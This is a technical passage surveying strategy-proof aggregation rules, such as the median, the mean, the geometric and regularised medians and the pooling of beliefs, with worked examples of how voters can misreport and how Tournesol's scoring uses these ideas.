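This doesn't give anyone a reason to misreport under the median. The three reviewers who want a 0 can raise the median to 10, but that would be the worst possible result for them. The two who want a 10 can't raise it at all.

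The mean is less sensitive, but it rewards misreporting. Suppose one of the reviewers who reported 10 actually thinks the paper deserves a 6. If he had reported 6, the mean would have been 3.2. By reporting 10 he raises it to 4, which is closer to the score he wants. The median is 0 whichever he reports.

The difference in sensitivity grows with the number of people. If 501 reviewers report 0 and 500 report 10, one reviewer who switches from 0 to 10 moves the median from 0 to 10, but moves the mean by only about 0.01. The median is still continuous, because it never moves farther than the report that changed. If the same reviewer switches from 0 to 0.1 instead, the median rises only to 0.1.

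Jia gives the minimum as a more extreme example. On a scale with no lower limit, one person can bring the minimum down as far as they like by reporting a low enough number. The minimum is still strategy-proof, because a person can never raise it above the lowest of the other reports, and lowering it below their own ideal point only makes the result worse for them.

An organiser who worries about careless or hostile reports as well as self-interested ones therefore has to look at sensitivity separately. Someone who enters a 10 by mistake can change the median in the example as much as someone who enters it deliberately. Small errors are less of a problem, even if everyone makes them. Jia proves that if no report changes by more than $\delta$, the result of a continuous strategy-proof rule in $d$ dimensions changes by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta$, however many people take part. If a thousand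 reviewers each make an error of at most 0.1, the median is off by at most 0.1, whereas the inequality that adds up all the changes would allow it to be off by 100. Jia uses the stronger bound in finding the best strategy-proof rule for reports that are lists of numbers.

### Continuity as an assumption

Topological social choice, which Graciela Chichilnisky founded in 1980, assumes continuity instead of deriving it from strategy-proofness. The possible preferences form a space $X$, and a rule turns the preferences of $k$ people into a single point of $X$. Chichilnisky asked when such a rule can be continuous, anonymous and unanimous, without requiring it to be strategy-proof.

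If the preferences are scores on a line, the mean and the median both meet her three requirements, but no rule meets them on a circle. For example, suppose that two people choose the hour for a daily job, so that 24:00 is the same time as 0:00, and the rule picks the time halfway between their reports. If one person reports 0:00 and the other's report moves gradually from 0:00 to 24:00, the halfway time moves from 0:00 to 12:00. At the end both people are reporting midnight again, so a unanimous rule has to return midnight, and the result must jump from 12:00 to 0:00.

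No other rule can avoid this. Suppose a continuous rule existed. If one person's report moves once round the clock while the other's stays at midnight, the result moves gradually and ends where it began, so it makes some whole number $w$ of trips round the clock, possibly zero or negative. By anonymity, the result also makes $w$ trips if the other person's report moves instead. If the two reports go round one after the other, the result therefore makes $2w$ trips.

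The two reports could also go round together. The earlier pattern of movement can change gradually into this one, and a gradual change can't alter a whole number of trips, so the result still goes round $2w$ times. But a unanimous rule must follow the common report, which goes round exactly once, so $2w=1$. This is impossible because $w$ is a whole number. For $k$ people the equation is $kw=1$, which has no whole-number solution when $k>1$.

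Chichilnisky's theorem covers spheres of every dimension, which arise when people report directions, such as the proportions in which to raise or cut several budgets. Chèze (2016), in *Topological aggregation, the twin paradox and the no show paradox*, proves that continuous rules on spheres also can't satisfy either the participation condition or the twin condition. The participation condition is meant to ensure that nobody does better by staying away, and the twin condition concerns what happens when a second person with the same preference joins.

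Whether a continuous, anonymous and unanimous rule exists depends on the shape of the space. As *On the homotopy type of choice spaces* (2018) recounts, Chichilnisky and Heal showed that for spaces built from finitely many simple pieces, such a rule exists for every number of people if and only if the space is *contractible*, meaning that it can shrink gradually to a single point without leaving itself. An interval or a disc is contractible, but a circle isn't. Weinberger later showed that the space must be contractible if such a rule exists for even one fixed number of people. According to *Intersecting families of sets and the topology of cones in economics*, no such rule exists for the space of all smooth preferences in three or more dimensions.

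With a finite number of options, the rankings are separate points, so we need a substitute for continuity. *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (2026) builds a geometric space out of rankings that may contain ties, and gives a condition under which a rule produces a continuous map on this space. If a rule that meets this condition is also anonymous and unanimous, every connected part of the space must be contractible.

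Euclidean space is contractible, and every unanimous strategy-proof rule there is continuous, so assuming continuity excludes none of these rules. For rankings, the assumption can exclude a great deal. Vannucci (2022), in *Agenda manipulation-proofness, stalemates, and redundant elicitation in preference aggregation*, sees no reason to treat continuity conditions for rankings as harmless technicalities. He cites Baigent's 1987 result that when people may submit any ranking, an anonymous and unanimous rule can't always turn similar sets of rankings into similar results. Vannucci accepts that a rule should respond to people's preferences, but regards continuity as a separate requirement.

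He also points to a result by Sato about rules that turn rankings without ties into one collective ranking. Sato's weak form of continuity requires that if one voter swaps two neighbouring options, the collective ranking changes by at most one such swap. A rule that meets this condition and resists manipulation in any of four senses must also satisfy Arrow's independence condition, under which the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two. If there are three or more options and the rule also respects unanimous preferences, Arrow's theorem implies that it is dictatorial.

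Vannucci objects that this establishes the link between strategy-proofness and independence only for rules that already satisfy the continuity condition. He describes rules that violate independence but are anonymous, unanimous and strategy-proof when people want the collective ranking to be close to their own. These rules may declare two options tied even when everyone prefers the same one.

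## What happens when each report is a list of numbers?

Many reports contain more than one number. A conference may ask reviewers to score originality and soundness separately, and one strategy-proof method of training language models pools lists of numbers that describe the labellers' reward functions. If each report is a list of $d$ numbers, each person's ideal result is a point in $\mathbb{R}^d$. In the simplest model, each person wants the result to be as close as possible to their ideal point in straight-line distance.

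When each report is a single number, someone whose ideal point lies above the result can only want a higher result. With two or more numbers, people can also accept a worse result on one number to get a better result on another. This gives individuals a new way to manipulate some rules and groups a reason to trade concessions.

### The coordinate-wise median

The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median separately in each position of the reported lists. Suppose three reviewers score a paper's originality and soundness at (8, 4), (4, 8) and (4, 4). The median is 4 for each, so the result is (4, 4).

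A reviewer who wants the result as close as possible to her ideal point cannot gain by misreporting on her own. While the other two reports stay fixed, she can put the originality score anywhere between the other two originality scores, and the same goes for soundness, so her menu of possible results is a rectangle. The squared distance from her ideal point is the sum of the squared misses on the two criteria. Honest scores make each miss as small as possible, so they give her the nearest point of the rectangle. With more people or more criteria, the menu is still a box with sides parallel to the axes. The argument also covers a reviewer who minds a miss on soundness more than a miss on originality, because making each miss as small as possible also minimises any weighted total.

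The strategy-proofness guarantee does not cover a reviewer for whom the right score on one criterion depends on the score on the other. Suppose the other reports are (4, 8) and (4, 4), where the second score is for soundness, and the remaining reviewer's ideal point is (6, 4). If she reports honestly, the result is (4, 4). If she mainly wants a total of 10, she can report a 6 for soundness and get (4, 6).

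Groups can manipulate the rule even when everyone cares only about how far the result is from their ideal. In the first example, the reviewers who want (8, 4) and (4, 8) can both report (6, 6). The result becomes (6, 6), and each of them is now about 2.83 away from the ideal instead of 4. Each now misses by 2 on both criteria, instead of by 4 on one and 0 on the other. The third reviewer, who had exactly what she wanted, is worse off. This can't happen when each report is a single number, because a rule that individuals can't manipulate then can't be manipulated by groups either.

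The two reviewers have to trust each other, however. If the second reports (6, 6) as agreed, the first does better by reporting his honest (8, 4), which gives (6, 4), a result 2 away from his own view. The second is then about 4.47 away from hers, worse off than if she had never made the deal.

An organiser who wants to prevent such deals has very few options. *Improved Lower Bounds and Output Augmentation for Facility Location Mechanisms* (2026) cites a theorem by Tang and colleagues about rules that may use chance and whose result shifts with the reports when they all shift together. In spaces such as the plane, the only rules of this kind that groups cannot manipulate are "2-dictatorial", meaning that the result always falls between the reports of two fixed people.

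When each report has three numbers, the coordinate-wise median can even return a result that everyone would like to change. Suppose three people are dividing a budget among three projects, and each wants to give all of it to a different project. They report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Two of the three people give each project 0, so the result is (0, 0, 0) and none of the budget is spent. Each person's report is at distance 1 from this result, but only about 0.82 from an equal split of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

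### The geometric median

The equal split is the *geometric median* of the three reports, the point with the smallest total distance to them. Its total distance is about 2.45, compared with 3 for (0, 0, 0). On a line, the geometric median is the ordinary median. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), who give the budget example in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, point out that the geometric median always lies in the convex hull of the reports, the smallest convex set containing them all. So if every reported budget adds up to 1, the result does too.

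As with the ordinary median, every report pulls the result towards itself with equal force. The geometric median is the point where these forces cancel, and a minority of colluding voters can't move it wherever they like. In two or more dimensions, though, a voter can change the direction of their report's pull by misreporting.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues show with three voters that a voter can gain by misreporting under the geometric median, which is the point where unit forces pulling toward each report cancel. Three unit forces cancel only if they are 120 degrees apart. Suppose the first voter reports a point so far to the right that its pull is almost exactly horizontal, the second reports (0, 0), and the third wants (0, 2). If the third voter reports honestly, the forces cancel at about (0.58, 1), which is 1.15 from her ideal point. If she reports (0, 3) instead, they cancel at about (0.87,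 1.5), which is only 1 away. Her misreport moves the first number further from her ideal, but it brings the second closer by a larger amount.

To measure how much a voter can gain, El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a rule *$\alpha$-strategyproof* if, whatever the others report,

$$\lVert f(t_i, r_{-i}) - t_i\rVert \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\,\lVert f(r_i, r_{-i}) - t_i\rVert$$

for every ideal point $t_i$ and every alternative report $r_i$. The honest result may be at most $1+\alpha$ times as far from the ideal point as the best result the voter could get. Ordinary strategy-proofness is the case $\alpha = 0$, and the example requires an $\alpha$ of about 0.15. Other configurations are much worse. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no value of $\alpha$, however large, works for every set of reports.

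The voter's menu explains why. With $V$ other voters, it consists of the points where their combined pull is at most one unit, since one more voter can balance no more than that. If $V$ is large, this set is small and lies around the others' own geometric median. At a small displacement $z$ from that median, their combined pull has a strength of about $V\lVert Hz\rVert$. Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average distance to their reports, and it records how quickly the group resists a move in each direction. The menu is therefore approximately the ellipsoid

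$$\lVert Hz\rVert \le 1/V.$$

At the honest result, the voter's pull has to balance everyone else's, so the line from the result to her ideal point runs in the direction of $Hz$. But at the point of the ellipsoid nearest to her ideal point, that line would have to be perpendicular to the surface, which is the direction of $H^2z$. The two directions always agree only if $H$ resists equally in every direction. Otherwise she can get closer by sliding the result along the surface. The angle between the two directions limits what she gains, and this leads to

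$$\alpha \;=\; \max_{x \ne 0}\; \frac{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert Hx\rVert}{\langle x, Hx\rangle} \;-\; 1.$$

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this $\alpha$ holds asymptotically when the other reports are independent draws from a smooth distribution over lists of at least five numbers and $H$ is taken from that distribution. As the number of voters grows, the probability that anyone can gain by a factor noticeably above $1+\alpha$ goes to zero.

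The strength of this guarantee depends on how opinions are spread. If they are spread equally in all directions, $\alpha$ is 0. If people disagree much more along one dimension than along the others, the group resists moves along that dimension only weakly, and $\alpha$ is large. Let $\Lambda$ be the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of $H$ (the strongest resistance) to the smallest (the weakest). Then $\alpha$ is at least $(1+\Lambda)/(2\sqrt{\Lambda}) - 1$ and at most $\Lambda - 1$. The lower bound is 0.25 for $\Lambda = 4$ and 4.05 for $\Lambda = 100$, so in the second case the guarantee does not rule out a fivefold gain.

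A voter who cuts her distance from the result by a large factor may still gain little. The menu shrinks in proportion to $1/V$, so in a big group only a voter whose ideal point is already very close to the result can do this. El-Mhamdi and colleagues think that strong incentives to misreport are unlikely in practice, because the voter's ideal point would have to be in a very precise place. They worry more about a vicious circle. A strategic voter does best to move her report towards the directions in which the others already disagree most. If everyone does this, the reports become more polarised, the incentive to misreport grows, and only the most divisive dimension ends up affecting the result.

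They also ran a simulation in two dimensions, with 500,000 reports from a bell-shaped distribution and 5,000 strategic voters who shared one ideal point. The largest gain found by a grid search rose as the distribution became more elongated. A grid search can miss better misreports, so the largest possible gain could be larger than the one found.

The problem gets worse if the polarised dimension is also the one voters care about most. El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose rescaling the space so that pulls along that dimension count for less, taking the geometric median there, and converting the result back. With the right rescaling, $\alpha$ falls to 0 for voters with given priorities. They leave open whether such a rescaling always exists and how to compute it.

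### Which rules are strategy-proof?

Kim and Roush showed in *Nonmanipulability in two dimensions* (1984) that when each report is a pair of numbers and people care only about the result's distance from their ideal point, every continuous, anonymous and strategy-proof rule takes a median with phantoms separately along each axis of some coordinate system. The axes don't have to match the criteria on the review form. For example, an editor could take the median of the reviewers' totals and the median of the differences between their two scores. If the reviews are (8, 4), (4, 8) and (4, 4), the median total is 12 and the median difference is 0, so the paper gets (6, 6). Taking the median on each criterion would give (4, 4).

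Kim and Roush also found that efficiency is impossible in three or more dimensions, so other rules besides the one in the earlier example can waste budget too. But in two dimensions, the ordinary coordinate-wise median of an odd number of reports is always Pareto efficient.

*Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters* (Border and Jordan, 1981 working paper, published in a journal in 1983) covers any number of dimensions and a wider range of preferences. Two people with the same ideal point may weight the numbers differently, but preferences are assumed to be *separable*, meaning that what a person wants on one number doesn't depend on the others. Under this assumption, every unanimous strategy-proof rule splits into a separate rule with phantoms for each number.

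The rule is tied to the original axes because reviewers can weight the scores differently. Suppose the editor instead takes the medians of the totals and differences, two reviewers report (4, 8) and (4, 4), and the third wants (6, 4). Her honest report gives (5, 5). Reporting (6, 6) gives (6, 6), which is further from her ideal point but has the originality score of 6 she wants. A reviewer who cares far more about originality than the other score would therefore misreport, while one who cares only about distance would stay honest.

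For people who care only about distance, there are no such differences in weights to exploit, and no axis is special in advance. Jia nevertheless obtains a similar conclusion in every finite dimension. Suppose that at least three people take part and that the rule is anonymous, unanimous and strategy-proof. Jia adds two conditions:

- If all the reports move by the same amount in the same direction, the result moves with them.
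- While the other reports stay fixed, one person can move the result only within a bounded region.

A rule meets all these conditions if and only if it always picks the $k$th lowest report along each axis in some fixed set of perpendicular axes. The rank $k$ may differ between axes but is never the lowest or the highest. With three people, the rule must therefore pick the median on every axis. The first added condition excludes phantoms, which stay fixed when the reports move, and the second excludes the minimum and the maximum. Jia doesn't assume continuity, because it follows from unanimity and strategy-proofness.

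The proof reduces a rule for $n$ people to one for $n-2$. For example, if a rule takes the median of five scores and three are fixed at 4, 6 and 8, a fourth score of 6 makes the result 6 whatever the fifth is. Jia shows that every rule covered by the theorem has a point like this 6 for each choice of the $n-2$ fixed reports, and that these points form a strategy-proof rule. Its menus are boxes that all share the same axes. If the smaller rule picks the $k$th lowest report along an axis, the original rule picks the $(k+1)$th, just as the second lowest of three becomes the third lowest of five in the example.

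### How much does the coordinate-wise median cost?

In the budget example, the coordinate-wise median has a total distance of 3, about 1.22 times the minimum of 2.45. Until recently, the best general bound on this ratio for lists of $d$ numbers was $\sqrt{d}$, which is 10 when $d$ is 100. The bound holds because the coordinate-wise median minimises the total of the absolute misses over all reports and numbers, and for each report the sum of the absolute misses is at least the straight-line distance and at most $\sqrt{d}$ times that distance.

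Gravin and Jia (2025), in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in $\mathbb{R}^d$*, showed that the ratio does not in fact grow without limit. For any number of people and any number of dimensions, the total distance is at most

$$\sqrt{6\sqrt{3} - 8} \;\approx\; 1.55$$

times the smallest possible. They also constructed examples whose ratios approach this value as the number of dimensions grows. In the plane the exact worst case is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

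Jia's 2026 preprint adds that no anonymous strategy-proof rule without chance has a better worst-case ratio than the coordinate-wise median, in any dimension and for any group of three or more. The proof first turns any supposedly better rule into one that satisfies the two added conditions, without raising its ratio. By the characterisation, the new rule picks a fixed rank along each of its fixed axes, such as the second lowest of five reports. Its mirror images, which in this example pick the second highest on some or all of the axes, have the same worst-case ratio. The results of the new rule and its mirror images are the corners of a box that contains the coordinate-wise median. Total distance is a convex function of the result, so it can't be larger at the median than at the worst corner.

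Rules that treat people differently can do slightly better than the coordinate-wise median in small groups. With four people and at least three dimensions, counting one person's report twice gives a worst-case ratio of $\sqrt{2}$, while the coordinate-wise median's is at least 1.488. For example, suppose the reports are (1, 1, 1), (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). Taking the lower of the two middle values in each position gives (0, 0, 0), whose total distance from the reports is about 7.73, compared with 5.20 for (1, 1, 1). Jia proves that this advantage disappears as the group grows, so no strategy-proof rule that avoids chance can guarantee a ratio below 1.55 for groups of every size in every dimension.

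The characterisation and the claim that nothing does better than 1.55 depend on the preprint, but the upper bound of 1.55 doesn't. Jia discloses that ChatGPT suggested a mathematical framework for one step of the characterisation, helped formalise and check the proof about large groups, and assisted with the literature search and the writing. He says he reviewed all the proofs and takes full responsibility for them.

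### When the reports are probabilities

Sometimes each person reports a probability distribution, such as the chances of a mild, a moderate and a severe flood season. The coordinate-wise median is unsuitable here because its numbers may not add up to 1. People may also care about the decision that follows from the pooled distribution, rather than how close it is to their own in straight-line distance.

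*Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) therefore models the decision as well. A group pools its members' beliefs and uses the pooled belief to divide its wealth among investments that pay off in different states of the world. The members have the same attitude to risk and all want the group to do well, but they disagree about how likely the states are. Each member judges the pooled belief by the expected utility of the resulting investment, calculated with their own probabilities.

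With two states, a belief is a single number, and people can gain by exaggerating when reports are averaged, just as they can with scores. If utility is logarithmic and two people put the chance of a flood at 0.2 and 0.4, they end up reporting 0 and 0.8, which moves the average from 0.3 to 0.4. For any number of people, the average settles at the linear median of their true beliefs, which is the median with evenly spaced phantoms.

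With three states, exaggeration can hurt everyone. If one person believes (1/2, 1/2, 0) and the other believes (0, 1/2, 1/2), the honest average is (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). Each gains by shifting weight to the state the other thinks impossible, and they end up reporting (2/3, 1/3, 0) and (0, 1/3, 2/3). The average is then (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which both like less than the honest average.

Almost no strategy-proof alternatives remain when each report is a distribution. Zhou proved in 1991 that if people may have any convex preferences over the possible results, a strategy-proof rule must either be dictatorial or return only results that lie on a single line. An organiser could still draw a line segment through the set of distributions and take the median of people's favourite points on it, but the rule could then never return most distributions. Border and Jordan's separate medians don't help, because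 raising one probability means lowering another, so preferences over distributions aren't separable.

Zhou's theorem doesn't quite settle the question for beliefs, because it requires that people can hold a wide range of preferences, and in the model of Chambers and colleagues a person's belief fixes the whole preference. Chambers and colleagues leave open whether this narrower range allows a useful strategy-proof rule for three or more states. They show that any such rule must give the same result when people's beliefs move part of the way towards that result. Averaging fails this test. Beliefs of 0.2 and 0.6 average 0.4, but if the second person moves to 0.4, the average drops to 0.3. The geometric median of an odd number of beliefs passes, because a report that moves straight towards the result still pulls in the same direction.

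Passing the test doesn't make the geometric median strategy-proof, but it does allow a weaker kind of protection when there are three or more people. Chambers and colleagues describe a game in which each person reports everyone's beliefs, not just their own. If all the reports agree, the group uses the geometric median of the reported beliefs. If one person dissents and proposes a different result, the group adopts it only if the beliefs the others attribute to him imply that he would not prefer it. If the participants know one another's beliefs, every equilibrium of this game produces the geometric median of their true beliefs.

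## Is it enough to limit each person's influence?

On a scale from 0 to 10, each of $n$ people can move the mean by at most $10/n$. Misreporting can therefore bring the mean at most $10/n$ closer to a person's ideal point. Since nobody can gain more than this, the mean is approximately strategy-proof with $\varepsilon = 10/n$.

Small gains can still add up to a large distortion. Suppose three people's true scores are 2, 2 and 9. The honest mean is 4.33. If everyone reports strategically, the reports are 0, 0 and 10, and the mean falls to 3.33. Now suppose 666 people have a true score of 2 and 333 have a true score of 9. Both means stay the same. Each person in the larger group lowers the mean by only 0.002, and each person in the smaller group raises it by 0.001, but together they lower it by one point.

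### Where strategic averaging ends up

Economists call this situation the average voting game, and Renault and Trannoy (2003) worked out its equilibrium in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*. If the result is below someone's ideal point, that person does best to raise their report until the result reaches the ideal point or the report reaches 10. If the result is above it, they lower their report in the same way. In equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own report, so everyone who wants a higher result reports 10 and everyone who wants a lower one reports 0. Only someone whose ideal point equals the result may report something in between.

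Only one result is possible in equilibrium. Suppose there were two equilibria, the first with a lower result than the second. Everyone whose ideal point is above the lower result reports 10 in the first equilibrium, and everyone whose ideal point is below the higher result reports 0 in the second. Each person belongs to at least one of these groups, so nobody reports less in the first equilibrium than in the second, and the first can't have the lower mean.

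Renault and Trannoy show that this single result is the linear median, the one with evenly spaced phantoms. If the ideal points are $t_1, \dots, t_n$, it is

$$y^* = \operatorname{med}\!\left(t_1, \dots, t_n,\ \tfrac{10}{n},\ \tfrac{20}{n},\ \dots,\ \tfrac{10(n-1)}{n}\right).$$

For true scores of 2, 2 and 9, the phantoms are 3.33 and 6.67, and the median of all five numbers is 3.33.

Other rules have similar equilibria. *An "Invisible Hand" in Votes* (Yamamura, 2008) considers any anonymous and continuous rule that can return every score and whose result rises whenever one person's report rises. Strategic voting under such a rule always leads to the median of the true scores and the phantoms. As with strategy-proof rules, the $k$th phantom is the result when $k$ people report the top of the scale and the rest report the bottom. For example, suppose an editor corrects for generous reviewers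 by dividing the average by 10, squaring it and multiplying by 10. With three reviewers, the phantoms are 1.11 and 4.44, so true scores of 2, 2 and 9 lead to a result of 2.

Yamamura and Kawasaki (2013) add, in *Generalized average rules as stable Nash mechanisms to implement generalized median rules*, that under the mean and rules like the editor's, people reach the equilibrium from any starting point if they keep giving their best response to one another's latest reports. Nunez and Xefteris point out in *Implementation via approval mechanisms* that the plain median has many equilibria. If all three reviewers report 9, no one can change the median alone, even if two of them want a 2. Honesty would serve those two at least as well, but neither gains by switching alone, so the bad result can persist. Yamamura and Kawasaki therefore suggest that where such equilibria are a serious problem,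 a manipulable rule with a unique equilibrium result may be a good alternative.

### How large the distortion can be

The distortion does not disappear in large groups. Put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $\mu$ be the honest mean. In a very large group, the equilibrium result $y$ equals the share of people who want more than $y$, because they are the ones who report 1. Their ideal points are all above $y$, so $\mu$ is at least $y^2$. At the other extreme, they all want 1 and everyone else wants $y$, so $\mu$ is at most $y + (1-y)y$. Rearranging these bounds gives

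$$1 - \sqrt{1-\mu} \;\le\; y \;\le\; \sqrt{\mu},$$

which Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, prove for people with different weights as well. If the honest mean is 0.5, the strategic result lies between 0.29 and 0.71.

Renault and Trannoy give this gap of 0.21 as the largest possible distortion, but their formula allows a gap of 0.25 when the honest mean is 0.25. Suppose that, on the original scale, 500 people want a 5 and 500 want a 0, so the honest mean is 2.5. If everyone who wants a 5 reports 10, the mean rises to exactly 5, even though each of them alone can move it by at most 0.005.

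Even so, the manipulated mean can represent a divided group better than an honest median. If 510 people want a 0 and 490 want a 10, the median is 0, while the mean is 4.9 and nobody can move it closer to their own preference by exaggerating. When the honest mean is 5, the plain median can lie anywhere on the scale, but the mean after strategic voting stays between 2.93 and 7.07. Renault and Trannoy argue that organisers should compare the results of rules when people vote strategically, instead of rejecting every rule that people can manipulate.

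They also describe real systems that work like an average vote. French firms must pay a training tax but may choose which institutions receive it, so the money is divided according to the average of the firms' choices, weighted by how much tax each pays. Firms, especially small ones, typically give everything to one institution. This fits the prediction that votes will be extreme, although a small firm might also do it to save trouble. Renault and Trannoy cite a laboratory experiment by Marchese and Montefiori in which people misreported less than the theory predicts, and the results fell between the honest mean and the strategic mean.

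### Approximate honesty in large groups

Two general theories start from the idea that people whose influence is small have little to gain from misreporting. One comes from *differential privacy*, a mathematical standard for protecting individuals in a dataset. A rule $f$ that uses chance is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two sets of reports $r$ and $s$ that differ in one person's report and any set $A$ of results,

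$$\Pr[f(r) \in A] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[f(s) \in A].$$

McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, observed that this also limits the gain from misreporting. If a person rates every possible result between 0 and 1, changing their report can raise their expected rating by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The gain is therefore at most $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$, which is close to $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small.

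An organiser can make the mean differentially private by adding random noise to it. For $n$ people, Laplace noise, whose probability density falls off as $e^{-|x|/b}$, gives $\varepsilon = 10/(nb)$. With a thousand people and $b = 0.1$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the noise changes the mean by 0.1 on average.

The noise adds little for people who care only about distance, because the bound of $10/n$ already limits their gains. It helps when a small change in the score has a large consequence. Suppose a paper needs a 6 for acceptance and a thousand scores average 5.995. Without noise, one person who changes a 0 to a 10 turns certain rejection into certain acceptance. With the noise, the same change raises the chance of acceptance from about 47.6 to 52.4 per cent.

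The protection has two weaknesses. First, the inequality holds for every report, so an honest report is nearly the best one only because all reports are. Second, the guarantee weakens quickly as more people coordinate. For $k$ people the factor is $e^{k\varepsilon}$, which for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is about 2.7 for ten people and 22,000 for a hundred.

Azevedo and Budish (2019) developed the other theory in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*. They assume finitely many possible reports and suppose that a participant expects the others' reports to be independent draws from some distribution $m$. Let $U_n(r \mid t, m)$ be the expected satisfaction of someone whose ideal point is $t$ and who reports $r$ in a group of $n$. A rule is *strategy-proof in the large* if, for every $m$ that gives each possible report a positive probability and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a group size $n_0$ such that

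$$U_n(t \mid t, m) \;\ge\; U_n(r \mid t, m) - \varepsilon$$

for all $n \ge n_0$, all ideal points $t$ and all reports $r$. This relaxes strategy-proofness in two ways: the honest report only has to be nearly optimal, and only on average over what the others might report.

The second relaxation allows discontinuous rules. Suppose an editor accepts a paper if the average report is at least 5, and each person's report is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10. However large the group, one person can decide the outcome in the rare case where the others' average is very close to 5. But with a thousand people, switching from 0 to 10 has only about a 4 per cent chance of changing the decision, and with 100,000 people about 0.4 per cent. The rule is strategy-proof in the large, although the worst-case gain from misreporting does not shrink as the group grows.

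Azevedo and Budish also show how to replace a manipulable rule with one that is strategy-proof in the large and produces nearly the same results in large groups. The organiser asks for honest reports and treats their frequencies as the participants' shared beliefs about one another. The organiser then computes how strategic participants with those beliefs would report and applies the original rule to the computed reports. If the original rule is the mean, the new rule is again the median with evenly spaced phantoms.

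The construction needs a continuity condition. In large groups, a small change in the shared beliefs, or in the frequency of each ideal point, must change the equilibrium result only slightly. Otherwise one person could make the computed result jump by slightly altering those frequencies.

Even the mean is strategy-proof in the large, since its bound of $10/n$ falls below any $\varepsilon$ in a big enough group. But the thousand people in the earlier example can still move it from 2.5 to 5. Limiting influence is enough if people have a small reason to be honest, such as a dislike of lying or the effort of working out a better report. If they have no such reason, or if someone organises a campaign, the total distortion can be as large as before.

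### The regularised median

The bound of $10/n$ also requires a limited scale, and it is small only when the group is large. On many websites most items have only a few ratings, so a single malicious user could decide an item's score. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires a rule to be *$L$-Lipschitz resilient*, meaning that removing any one person's reports changes each result by at most $L$. Then $F$ malicious users can move a score by at most $FL$ from what it would be without them. Unlike the inequality that defined continuity, this bound depends on the number of malicious users rather than on how far their reports move.

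Neither the mean nor the median has this property on an unlimited scale. Allouah and colleagues replace the median with the *quadratically regularised median*,

$$\operatorname{QrMed}_L(r) = \arg\min_{z}\left(\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}|z - r_i|\right).$$

Each report pulls the result towards itself with a force of 1, as under the ordinary median. The added quadratic term pulls it towards 0 with a force of $|z|/L$. Suppose three people report 8. If $L = 1$, their combined force of 3 balances the pull towards 0 when the result is 3. If $L = 10$, the pull towards 0 is only 0.8 at 8, which is less than their combined force, so the result is 8.

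Allouah and colleagues prove that this rule is $L$-Lipschitz resilient. They leave the strategy-proofness of their wider system as an open question, but for a single score one can derive it directly from the formula. The following derivation is not theirs. Fix everyone's report except person $i$'s, and let

$$g(z) = \frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_{j \ne i}|z - r_j|.$$

The slope of $g$ increases steadily with $z$, apart from upward jumps at the other reports. Let $a$ be the point where it passes $-1$ and $b$ the point where it passes $1$. Person $i$ adds $|z - r_i|$, whose slope is $-1$ to the left of $r_i$ and $1$ to the right. If $r_i$ is above $b$, the total slope passes zero at $b$. If $r_i$ is below $a$, it passes zero at $a$. If $r_i$ lies between them, it passes zero at $r_i$ itself. Hence

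$$\operatorname{QrMed}_L(r) = \min\{b,\ \max\{a,\ r_i\}\}.$$

The rule clips person $i$'s report to an interval that person $i$ cannot change. An honest report gives the point in this interval closest to their ideal point, so the rule is strategy-proof for anyone with single-peaked preferences.

The same calculation shows how much influence each person can have. The slope of $g$ rises by at least $1/L$ per unit, so $a$ and $b$ are at most $2L$ apart. Without person $i$, the result is where the slope of $g$ passes zero, which is at most $L$ from either $a$ or $b$. Removing a report therefore moves the result by at most $L$, while replacing one extreme report with the opposite extreme can move it by up to $2L$.

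Since the regularised median is strategy-proof and anonymous and uses only ideal points, Moulin's theorem implies that it is also a median with phantoms. To find them, let $k$ people report extremely high numbers and the rest extremely low ones. The forces balance at $L(2k-n)$, so the phantoms are

$$-nL,\ -(n-2)L,\ \dots,\ (n-2)L,\ nL.$$

For three people and $L = 1$, the phantoms are $-3$, $-1$, 1 and 3, so if all three people report 8, the median is 3. These phantoms are evenly spaced, like those that emerge when people manipulate the mean. On a scale from 0 to 10, the two sets are the same if the pull is towards 5 instead of 0, $L = 5/n$, and the set for the mean includes the ends of the scale.

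Limiting each person's influence violates unanimity, because the result can differ from a score that everyone reports. If $n$ people all report the same positive number, the result is that number or $nL$, whichever is smaller. With $L = 1$, three people who all want an 8 get a 3, although they would all prefer a higher score, and it takes at least eight people to get an 8.

In return, the rule is much less sensitive than the plain median when the group is divided. In the earlier example with reports of 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, if one person switches from 0 to 10, the regularised median with $L = 1$ rises from 0 to 1, while the plain median rises from 0 to 10.

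### The rule in use at Tournesol

Tournesol is a website where users compare pairs of YouTube videos and say which one they would recommend more widely. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Tournesol has used to compute its scores since September 2023. When the paper was written, more than 10,000 users had made over 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos.

The system first estimates each user's scores from their comparisons and puts them on a common scale. It then combines the scores for each video with a variant of the regularised median, using $L = 0.1$. The variant targets the 0.2 quantile instead of the median, to favour videos that most users consider good over those that half love and half reject. For display, the system converts the combined score $x$ to $100x/\sqrt{1+x^2}$.

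The failure of unanimity serves a purpose here. Each account's vote has a weight of at most 1, so two accounts can't raise $x$ above 0.2, which corresponds to a displayed score of 19.6. Tournesol doesn't recommend videos that score below 20, so it recommends a video only if at least three accounts support it.

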